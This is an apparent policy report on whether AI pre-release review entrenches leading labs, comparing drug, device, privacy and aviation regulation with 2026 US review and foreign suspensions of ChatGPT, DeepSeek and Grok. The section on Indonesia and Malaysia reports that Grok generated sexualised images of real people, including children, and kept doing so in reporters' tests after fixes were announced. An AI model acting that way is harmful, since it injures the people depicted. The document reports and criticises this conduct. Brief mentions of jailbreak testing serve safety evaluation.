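The fall in the number of firms introducing new drugs is limited evidence of entrenchment, because there were only a third as many new drugs and fewer firms would have had one anyway. The largest firms' share of innovation is better evidence. Measured in dollars, the four largest firms' innovation rose from about $293 million to $354 million between the first period and the last, while all other firms' innovation fell by 60%. With only 76 drugs in the last period, a few bestsellers could account for much of that shift. The four firms' share of total sales had hardly changed by 1971, so any entrenchment appeared first in who developed new drugs.

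Large companies with foreign factories and sales staff could also earn money and gain experience abroad while they waited for American approval of a drug, which was much harder for small domestic firms. Of the American-discovered drugs that reached Britain in 1960–62, two-thirds had gone on sale in the United States first. Of those that arrived in 1972–74, about two-thirds either reached Americans later or had not reached them at all.

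*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) provides the most direct evidence of entrenchment. Thomas grouped companies by research budget and again used Britain as the comparison. FDA rules caused "devastating reductions in research productivity" at smaller American firms. The largest firms lost only a little productivity and apparently came out ahead, because the sales they gained from weaker competition more than made up for the loss.

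The 1962 rules did not keep small firms out of drug research permanently. NBER's *Economics of the Pharmaceutical Industry* accepts that the rules favoured large firms but describes how biotechnology later changed the industry's structure, as more discoveries came from small companies. Many of those companies still depend on a larger firm to reach the market, and often license a drug to one that pays for the trials and takes it through approval.

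### An honest regulator that is still learning

Large firms gained from a law that hurt their competitors, which counts as capture if we follow Stigler's advice and judge a regulation by who benefits. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed mathematically that an honest regulator could produce much the same pattern.

In his model, each product does harm at some true rate that the regulator can't observe. Trials reveal that rate only gradually because chance also affects their results. Approving a dangerous product damages the regulator's reputation for safety, and a recall won't restore it, so the regulator has a reason to wait for more evidence. But patients want treatment, so waiting also hurts the regulator politically. The regulator does best to approve a product once its estimated harm falls below a threshold, which is strict at first and relaxes as the regulator becomes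 more certain.

Some firms are more careful than others, and the regulator learns about a firm from its earlier products. A firm it knows well therefore starts each review with less uncertainty to remove. If V is the uncertainty at the start, measured as a variance, and σ² is how noisy the evidence is, the uncertainty left after t months of review is

S = 1 / (1/V + t/σ²).

Suppose the regulator's initial uncertainty, V, is 2 for a newcomer, with 1 from uncertainty about the product and 1 from uncertainty about the firm. In Carpenter's model, uncertainty about the firm falls to 0.1 after nine approved products, so an established firm starts with a V of 1.1. Let the noise in the evidence, σ², be 12, and suppose the regulator approves a safe product when its remaining uncertainty, S, reaches 0.5, which is a simpler rule than Carpenter's. The newcomer then waits 18 months and the established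 firm about 13, even though their products are equally safe and neither firm has lobbied anyone. Carpenter shows that an established firm can keep this advantage even with a slightly worse than average safety record, because the regulator is less uncertain about it.

Firms that enter a market first also benefit because the agency reviews later drugs for the same disease more slowly. If the first drug cures 60% of patients, an equally good second drug can help only 60% of the remaining 40%, or 24% of the total. Patients who already have a treatment stop pressing the agency to approve another. Large firms benefit from this if they tend to enter new markets earlier.

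Carpenter's explanation and capture predict different things in three places:

- If familiarity is the cause, large firms' advantage should shrink or vanish once researchers compare firms with the same number of earlier applications.
- A firm's safety reputation should affect how quickly it gets approval. Capture theory gives no reason to expect that.
- The advantage of entering first should depend on how well organised the patients are, whereas under capture the producers' organisation should matter.

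In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) studied 766 drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. They included drugs the agency never approved, which almost all earlier studies had left out. The largest firms got decisions about two years faster than the smallest. But when the researchers controlled for each firm's earlier applications, the effect of size fell by 29%, and when they added mergers it fell by 60%. Familiarity and early entry explained up to 70% of the advantage. Political clout, which they measured by lobbying, the firm's age and whether it was American, had no consistent effect.

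This is good evidence against assuming capture, but it doesn't rule capture out. Almost a third of the advantage remains unexplained even on the most favourable estimate. The researchers used lobbying figures from 1997 and 1998 to represent the whole period. They acknowledge that they could not observe drugs that companies abandoned before applying, which may be where small firms lose most.

A review that takes five months longer affects a newcomer in much the same way whatever the reason for the delay. Carpenter warns that insulating an agency from politics won't put large and small firms on an equal footing. Critics of AI approval could therefore be right that it would favour the leading labs, even if those labs never influenced any official. Rules against lobbying or conflicts of interest would do little to reduce that advantage.

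### Medical devices

Entering early can also be a disadvantage. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk medical device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the next one. That implies roughly 28 months for the first company and 21 for the second. She estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

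The delay seems to have come more from uncertainty about what an application should contain than from the novelty of the technology, which mattered little. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers approvals from 1977 to 2007, Stern reports that review times for later entrants fell by about 40% when the required content became clearer. A pioneer and its reviewers have to work out which tests are appropriate, and the next applicant can use the same tests.

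So the device rules penalised whichever company went first, even if it was an incumbent. But small companies were less likely to go first, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, which recounts a talk by Stern. She suggested that the FDA could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance sooner.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compares established types of medical device for which the FDA relaxed its rules with others for which it did not. After the rules were relaxed, more firms entered the affected markets, the number and quality of new technologies rose, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. Innovation grew most among small firms and those with little experience of regulation, as one would expect if approval had been holding them back.

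*Regulating the Innovators*, the libertarian Cato Institute's brief on an earlier draft, adds that deregulation can make medical devices safer. That finding is hard to extend to frontier AI. The FDA relaxed its rules for types of device that doctors had already used, and presumably chose ones it considered low-risk. A regulator assessing the most capable model yet built has no such history of use to rely on.

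### Privacy rules without prior approval

Some critics of approval rules would rather have governments set general rules and punish companies that break them. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), works this way. Since May 25, 2018, companies have had to follow its rules on personal data, but they don't need a regulator's permission to launch a product.

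*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained market share, but not necessarily more business, because the market shrank.

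Johnson and colleagues suggest two reasons why a privacy law might help large suppliers. Large suppliers can spread the cost of compliance over more business, and websites that have to use fewer suppliers may keep the one with the better product. The second reason depends on the websites' choices, not on regulators. AI customers might likewise drop lesser-known developers and keep the leading labs if they became liable for harm done with the models they use.

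Johnson and colleagues report that overall supplier use and concentration had returned to their earlier paths by the end of 2018, though the change persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators scrutinised most. Seven months of higher concentration is far milder than what happened to small drug companies after 1962, but it still counts against the idea that a government can protect newcomers merely by avoiding an approval regime.

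### The Boeing 737 MAX

All of this research concerns standing rules. The Boeing 737 MAX, which the US government approved and later grounded, is a better comparison for a suspension.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down and that a single faulty sensor could trigger. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the MAX, it let Boeing employees do part of the checking on its behalf. The FAA has long delegated work this way because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the designs. Opponents of AI approval can fairly cite the MAX as a case where a regulator depended on a leading firm's expertise and official approval made a dangerous product look safe.

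Supporters of holds can point to the FAA's later grounding of the MAX, which began in March 2019 and ended 20 months later, on November 18, 2020. According to AVweb's *737 MAX*, the agency made every finding on the MCAS changes itself rather than simply accepting Boeing's word that the aircraft was fixed, and it opened its proposed requirements to 45 days of public comment.

The FAA published the final conditions in Airworthiness Directive 2020-24-02. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, lists six design problems and one maintenance problem that the FAA required Boeing and the airlines to correct. Three of the design problems concerned MCAS alone.

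| Condition for return | Who had to meet it | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS must compare two sensors and have less power to push the nose down | Boeing, then the airlines that installed the software | The FAA; an independent Technical Advisory Board also reviewed Boeing's proposed fixes |
| Pilots must get a standard alert when the sensors disagree | Boeing and the airlines | The FAA |
| Pilots must complete new training | Each airline | The FAA, which approved every US airline's programme |
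| Aircraft built during the grounding must each pass an inspection | Boeing | The FAA, in person, before it issued a certificate |

FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes most of these checks. After the FAA lifted the grounding order, airlines still had to get their training approved before they could fly the aircraft again (AIN, *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max*, 2020). European regulators reviewed the design themselves and published their findings and conditions two months later (EASA, *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report*, 2021), so Boeing could not rely on a lenient FAA decision to reopen its other markets.

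FLYING reported that the FAA's administrator had "100 percent confidence" in the aircraft, while victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the review and alleged close ties between the agency and Boeing. These critics could at least read the conditions and dispute them, whereas Anthropic's customers had no document setting out conditions when Commerce lifted its order in June 2026 in exchange for open-ended promises.

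The 20-month grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX hurt an incumbent rather than entrenching it, but it probably didn't help a newcomer either. Nobody could design, build and certify a rival airliner in that time, so Airbus, the other established manufacturer, was the most likely to benefit. A long hold on one leading AI model could similarly send most of its customers to the other leading labs.

### What carries over to AI

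These industries differ from AI most in their timescales. Peltzman valued a new drug over a life of 15 years or more, and a delay of 7.2 months, like the one Stern found for devices, would take up at most 4% of that life. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 in October. A seven-month review would have lasted longer than the gap between the two releases, and a 20-month grounding would have amounted to a permanent ban. Delay would therefore do more damage in AI than in any of these industries.

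Familiarity could also matter more in AI than in drugs, because there are so few leading developers. A regulator that reviewed several models a year from each would soon know them all, and only newcomers would be unfamiliar. But a developer's record may be a poorer guide than a drug company's. GPT-6.1 Astra was less safe than its predecessor, so a regulator could have made a mistake by reviewing the new model less strictly because of its familiarity with OpenAI.

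The small number of firms would also make favouritism hard to detect. Carpenter and colleagues could separate familiarity from political influence because they had data on hundreds of drugs from many kinds of company. In AI, the firms with the most applications would also be the largest and best connected. If they got faster approvals, nobody could tell from the statistics whether familiarity, size or connections were responsible.

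AI also has no settled safety test, which could hurt newcomers under Carpenter's formula. If tests are half as informative, σ² doubles from 12 to 24. The newcomer then waits 36 months and the familiar firm about 26, so the gap grows from five months to ten. The problem may be worse in practice because Carpenter's model assumes that a product's danger stays constant while the regulator studies it, but attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. Stern's findings suggest that publishing what an application must contain would partly help. The first developer through the process would still bear the cost of working out the tests, but in AI that developer is likely to be one of the richest labs.

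AI differs most from drugs in the cost of entry. American regulation roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug, enough to ruin many small research programmes. Approval would add a much smaller proportion to the cost of training a frontier model, so Thomas's result is unlikely to recur among frontier developers. It could recur among smaller developers that adapt existing models, if the law covers them. They might respond as small biotechnology companies did, by handing their work to a large firm that knows how to get it approved. New ideas would still reach the public, but the leading labs would control more of the sales.

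## Who gains from US pre-release review

Since June 2026 the United States has had a system for reviewing AI models before release, which offers more direct evidence than analogies to drugs and devices. Officials keep most of the system secret, but enough is known to check some of what critics of approval predicted.

### What the June order set up

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to set up classified hacking tests and a voluntary review of covered frontier models. The National Security Agency uses the tests to designate which models are covered. Under the text the White House published, a developer can ask whether a model it is building will be covered. After the review, the government and the developer jointly choose which "trusted partners" get the model early.

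The government gets 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to those partners. The partner stage adds more time before general sale, and the order sets no limit on its length. A draft that leaked in May, which Trump declined to sign, allowed 90 days for the government's review. Cutting that to 30 was a concession to developers, but a long partner stage could offset the time saved.

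Two less noticed provisions of the order matter to newcomers. Officials share their benchmark assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide which developers learn where the threshold is. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a startup that officials ignored could not sue under it.

The administration gave up little by disclaiming mandatory licensing in section 3(c) of the order. Just Security points out that a licence requirement would have been unlawful without statutory authority, and that the order invokes none.

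### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process weeks before the framework existed. The company had planned an open launch in late June, but the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

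OpenAI's own assessment was milder. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. This result put Sol below the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

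The limited preview began on June 26. Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and the launch plan called for 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The company did not identify any of the roughly 20 customers, AsiaOne reported. In its announcement, OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

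CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the company had the go-ahead (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI publicly released all three models on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 13 days made GPT-5.6 any safer.

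The approved customers also gained, because for 13 days they had a model that their competitors could not buy. A security firm on the list could have sold work done with Sol while a rival was still using GPT-5.5. Nobody has published the names or the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials chose firms that protect critical systems or firms that were already well connected.

### What "voluntary" meant after June 12

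The White House denied having approved anything. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official described the order accurately, and OpenAI is not known to have received a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

Twelve days after Howard Lutnick's department forced Fable offline, he discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI explained its cooperation by calling the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it didn't think it could simply launch the model.

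Critics with very different politics concluded that the system was voluntary in name only. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary preapproval regime on the day the preview began. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every future frontier model. It objects to who holds the power and on what terms, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with judicial review.

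The threat explains only part of what OpenAI did. According to Axios' source, the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, and CAISI had been testing unreleased models for some time. Some form of review would probably have happened without the June 12 letter, but the letter changed what a company could expect if it refused. Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable is still the only known case of a developer turning officials down, and it ended in a shutdown within hours.

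An informal request is also harder to challenge than a formal rule. Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block a permit requirement with no plausible basis in statute. But when a company agrees to a request, a court has no order to review, and the customers left off the list have even less to contest.

By September, pre-release review looked routine. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra and said that although the process was voluntary, "we of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI released the model on September 3. It was the company's first to reach the Critical level for hacking, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

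### The framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline and briefed a selected group of companies at the White House on August 4. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, also lists Microsoft and gives a total of more than ten companies. Officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

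Reports conflict on how much of the framework the leading labs had seen in advance. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft. Semafor's sources said before the briefing that the same three companies had yet to see the details. Both accounts could be true if the labs commented on an early or partial version. The difference matters to the capture objection because commenting on a draft gives a company a chance to shape the rules, whereas attending a briefing only lets it learn them early.

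The White House official who spoke to Axios said officials were talking to "many more" companies than those three, and that the details being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" them "to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would get the details. The public knows about the framework's contents mostly from anonymous accounts, especially those in Axios' *Scoop*.

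| | In the published order | Reported about the framework | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified hacking threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Developers should submit models as close to launch as possible | How long the partner stage may last |
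| Reviewers | The NSA director designates covered models | Several officials take part, not one office | Who decides that a review is over |
| Early users | Developer and government choose them together | No names or criteria | Whether foreign governments qualify |

During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it, and limit its own employees' access. Nolan points out that earlier governance proposals often overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. Limiting employees' access could hurt a lab that relies on its newest model for its own research.

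The exemption for open models drew the most attention. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported it in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* the morning after the briefing. Axios' sources said the framework also contains an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

Smaller and open-source labs were unhappy even though the rules seemed to spare them. They told Nolan they feared customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a related worry that companies that officials had not briefed might stay out of the review because they knew too little about it.

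Other organisations took up the complaint. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices on September 1 for records about the framework. Eight days later 28 groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer advocates at Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), said that sharing it only with the largest companies might "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The signatories are advocacy groups and think tanks, not AI developers, so the letter is evidence that the concern was widespread but not that any particular startup was harmed.

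In mid-October, the framework was still unpublished, and Conner listed basic open questions, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By late November, Congress had passed nothing to replace it. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would move oversight to a civilian-led federal framework. The labs' September accord at the White House to police themselves was also voluntary.

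### The leaders carry most of the burden

So far, US pre-release review has weighed most heavily on large firms, contrary to the argument that approval regimes cost small firms the most. The companies known to have had releases stopped or delayed are Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. A startup that adapts someone else's model for a few million dollars would then have no review costs.

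The delay is significant for the leading developers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely 56 days after GPT-5.6, so a full 30-day review would take up more than half the time between two such launches. The review also comes at the end of development, because officials want models that are nearly ready, and by then a developer has less other work to do while it waits. But this timing lets officials test something close to the product people will use.

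A newcomer that reached the threshold would be much worse off than OpenAI, which could keep selling GPT-5.5 while it waited. A company whose first product was a closed frontier model might have nothing on general sale for 43 days if it went through the full 30-day review and then a 13-day partner stage like GPT-5.6's.

The testing is expensive too. OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on Nvidia's A100 chips, on automated attempts to jailbreak GPT-5.6. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that comes to about $1 million, which is negligible for OpenAI but 2% of revenue for a firm earning $50 million. The order doesn't require this much testing, but a newcomer that can't see the standard may feel it has to match the leaders' testing.

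### Insiders know the rules

The evidence on secrecy supports the critics better. The companies at the August briefing can plan a launch around the review, while Stan describes everyone else as working blind. The briefed companies' advantage should grow with each model they submit, because seeing which ones officials designate helps them estimate the classified threshold.

Altman described this kind of learning in July. Smillie quotes him as expecting the next review to be "much smoother" because OpenAI now understood the process and would "know how to go with it better". Carpenter's model of drug approval predicts a similar advantage for firms the regulator already knows, even without favouritism, and in AI the company also learns about the regulator.

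The order lets a newcomer ask whether its model is covered, but the newcomer would have to know whom to ask. 高 reports that the White House had not put any single department or official in charge, and that the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, were leading the work together. OpenAI's chief executive already had their attention, and in early September Lutnick interviewed him on stage at a meeting of G20 ministers. Such access doesn't prove OpenAI got anything improper, but a startup with a question about the threshold is unlikely to have it.

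National security explains only some of the secrecy. If officials published the benchmarks, developers could train their models to score below the threshold, and attackers might learn what the government fears most. Neither reason applies to the steps of a review or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The 28 groups accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions but asked for the standards, structure and operational details.

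Little evidence suggests that the leading labs sought this secrecy. OpenAI publicly objected to customer-by-customer approval, which makes it less likely that it designed the process to keep rivals out. It was less critical after its second review, when Altman called the process "productive". A company can come to favor a system it did not ask for, particularly once it has learned how to get through it and its competitors haven't.

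### What the exemption for open models does

The exemption for open models weakens the usual regulatory-capture argument, because those models are among the main competitors to the leading labs' products. A company trying to catch up can avoid the review by publishing its weights. So can Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open models worry Washington most, according to Nolan.

Leaving open models out of pre-release review is also hard to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall an open model, so a review before publication is more valuable for it than for a model that stays on a company's servers. The lack of review matters more than the reported promise not to restrict open models after release, because a restriction would do little by then. Officials may have left out Chinese labs because they assumed those labs would never volunteer, but that doesn't explain why they left out American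 ones.

高 describes Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as a camp that opposes early limits on open-weight models. Nvidia's staff attended the August briefing, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Lutnick and Trump the week before, according to Axios. If the companies' lobbying produced the exemption, it would be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens a rule. The public evidence consists of a motive and some meetings, which is enough to justify an investigation but not to conclude that lobbying produced the exemption.

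Smaller labs fear that a "government-approved" label would turn the exemption into a disadvantage. If hospitals and banks started to buy only models that had passed federal review, closed models from the leading labs would qualify, but an open model might be unable to, however safe it was. That would be worth far more to the leading labs than the 13 days OpenAI lost in June and July. No published evidence shows that buyers have begun to require review, though the framework was only ten weeks old when Conner wrote about it.

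### The data that would decide it

The obvious first step is to compare review times by size of firm. To separate size from familiarity, the comparison would need to account for how many models each developer had submitted before, as Carpenter and colleagues did for drugs. If a newcomer's third model still took longer to review than an equally capable third model from a leading lab, favouritism would become a more serious possibility. If the gap closed as officials got to know the newcomer, familiarity would be the better explanation.

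There will not be enough reviews for averages to be reliable. The drug study covered 766 applications, while CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May. Still, if CAISI published the developer, start date and finish date for each one, outsiders would have much more evidence than they do now. For the few models that officials have delayed, a record of what they asked the developer to change would be more useful than any average, because it would show whether the delay made the model safer.

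Other gaps in the evidence would require different records. Carpenter and colleagues could not observe drugs that companies abandoned before applying. Developers that asked about coverage and got no answer, or chose not to build a covered model, would be similarly hard to observe. Officials would have to log those inquiries. A list of trusted partners, including their investments in and contracts with developers, would show who got a head start and why. Buyers' contracts would show whether federal review had become a condition of sale.

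If Protect Democracy's lawsuit succeeds, the public will learn which companies took part in the review system, but not how long any of them waited. The group's request covers the framework, the participating companies and the legal authority for the system.

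## How other countries have suspended AI services and let them return

Several governments had taken AI services offline and let them return before the United States did so in June 2026. Italy and South Korea acted over personal data, and Indonesia and Malaysia acted over sexual images. These cases show which conditions companies met, who checked, and whether the repairs lasted, but not how to judge a model that can hack or help someone make a weapon.

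### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of this from the press and opened an investigation. On March 30 its president barred OpenAI under the GDPR from processing the data of people in Italy. According to IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company blocked Italian users. OpenAI had 20 days to answer the complaints.

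Garante Privacy later fined OpenAI in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). It estimated that the leak could have affected 440 people in Italy, out of 1.8 million monthly users, and accepted that the company had fixed the bug quickly. Its larger complaints were that OpenAI had not told people it was training models on their data, had no legal basis for doing so, produced false statements about people, and did not check users' ages.

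The two sides met by video on April 5. Six days later the regulator published nine conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by April 30, and the ban would lift once it did. The other two concerned longer-term work. None of the nine mentioned the bug. These five show the range:

| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI reported doing |
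|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains on their data | April 30 | Published a new privacy policy |
| Let people correct false statements about themselves, or delete their data if correction is technically impossible | April 30 | Took requests by form and email while it went on researching correction |
| Ask users' ages and exclude minors | April 30 | Blocked under-13s and asked 13- to 17-year-olds to confirm a parent's permission |
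| Submit a plan for verifying ages | May 31, to start by September 30 | Suggested several methods in May and chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed in advance | May 15 | Gave a newspaper interview and bought space in two newspapers |

OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had met the first seven conditions. The Garante lifted the ban the same day, 29 days after it began, and ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) carried its explanation. The regulator can't have spent long testing the changes. The new notices and forms were visible on OpenAI's website, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it kept objectors' data out of training. The age gate relied on the age a user typed in, as the condition allowed, so a twelve-year-old could get past it by lying.

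Of the nine conditions, the one about false statements comes closest to addressing a defect in the model itself. The Garante recognised that correction might be impossible and accepted deletion instead, which OpenAI could do. But in November 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT returned to Italy, the regulator still considered the inaccuracy, one of the original reasons for the ban, far from resolved.

OpenAI did worst on the media campaign, a condition due after access returned. It ran newspaper notices on a single day, and the Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed them with the regulator. When OpenAI proposed radio and television messages, the Garante said the newspaper and television plans fell below its expectations. The Garante had reserved the right to take urgent action again, but it left ChatGPT running. Seventeen months after the missed deadline, it fined OpenAI €15 million, of which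 €5.68 million was for the failed campaign. A regulator that restores access before a company has met every condition needs a penalty short of another shutdown, and needs to impose it sooner than the Garante did.

In March 2026 Rome's trial court annulled the decision, removing even that penalty (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had gained a recognised EU base in Ireland in February 2024, so the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish regulator before deciding it. The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken privacy law (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, 2026).

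The ban still changed the product. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with the privacy notice, the opt-out from training and the age checks, all introduced within weeks, and says OpenAI probably would not have made such changes voluntarily.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea, 2025

A chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek drew millions of downloads in January 2025. On January 28, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores and was not subject to EU privacy law.

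The Garante found DeepSeek's reply wholly inadequate and on January 30 ordered the company to immediately stop processing Italians' data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists an English-only privacy policy, storage in China and the lack of an EU representative among the violations. The regulator called this limit on processing "definitive", though its investigation was still open, and did not say what DeepSeek could do to have it lifted.

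The order largely failed. DeepSeek's website still worked on the day the Garante issued the order. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, explains that the regulator wrote to an association of internet providers but could not make the providers block the site. Italian law lets authorities demand such blocks for pirated football and illegal betting, but not for privacy violations.

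More than ten months later, officials at Italy's competition authority typed a greeting into DeepSeek's chatbot and got an answer (AGCM, 2025). They were handling a separate complaint that DeepSeek gave users too little warning about invented answers. The company agreed to display permanent warnings in Italian, and AGCM (2026) announced in April 2026 that they had appeared. One Italian authority had negotiated how DeepSeek should warn Italian users while another authority's order forbade it to process their data. DeepSeek was excluded only from the app stores, although Cross-Border Data Forum describes it as "effectively excluded from the Italian market".

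DeepSeek cooperated much more with South Korea. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, sent the company questions at the end of January and analysed the app's data traffic itself. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and accepted the commission's recommendation to pause new downloads from February 15. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

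On April 24, the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent the text of their prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. It had stopped the prompt transfers on April 10, and the commission told it to have the transferred prompts destroyed and to establish a legal basis for its other foreign transfers. Downloads resumed on April 28, after a 72-day suspension, with a revised privacy policy. The company still had to report to the commission on the remaining work.

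Korea's pause was milder than Italy's ban and gave DeepSeek a way to end it, which may be why the company cooperated. DeepSeek may also have valued the Korean market more than Italy's.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Some of the resulting images showed children. Indonesia's communications ministry publicly warned that it might block Grok, then blocked it on January 10, 2026.

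Malaysia followed a day later. Its communications regulator had sent formal notices to X and xAI on January 3 and 8, demanding effective safeguards. The companies replied mainly by pointing to their tools for reporting abuse. The regulator rejected this because users can report an image only after someone has made it. It said the block would last until the companies had put effective safeguards in place.

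X announced on January 14 that it would stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on January 23, saying that X had made the changes it required. Indonesia restored access on February 1, after X sent a letter describing its measures. Indonesia warned that it would block Grok again if it found further violations.

Neither Malaysia nor Indonesia published a test of how often the new safeguards failed. When Reuters reporters tried the Grok chatbot in late January, it still made sexualised images in most cases, even after they told it that the people shown had not consented. The reporters used the chatbot directly and from other countries, so their results don't prove that the safeguards failed there. But the results are a good reason to distrust a repair that officials accept based on a company's letter.

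When the Garante faced the same problem in 2025, it warned people who used general tools such as Grok and ChatGPT to make deepfakes, but it temporarily barred Clothoff, an app that undresses people in photographs, from processing personal data, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). The public loses very little when an app like Clothoff is blocked, whereas blocking Grok also stopped people from using it for ordinary work.

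### The suspensions compared

| | ChatGPT, Italy | DeepSeek, Italy | DeepSeek, South Korea | Grok, Indonesia | Grok, Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A data leak, then wider privacy failings | Privacy failings and an inadequate reply | Undisclosed data transfers | Sexual deepfakes | Sexual deepfakes |
| Legal basis | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | A recommendation under privacy law, which DeepSeek accepted | 2020 ministry rules for online services | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 |
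| Notice | No formal warning known | A request for information two days before | Questions two weeks before | A public warning days before | Two formal notices within eight days |
| Duration | 29 days | No end date; still continuing in March 2026 | 72 days, for new downloads only | 22 days | 12 days |
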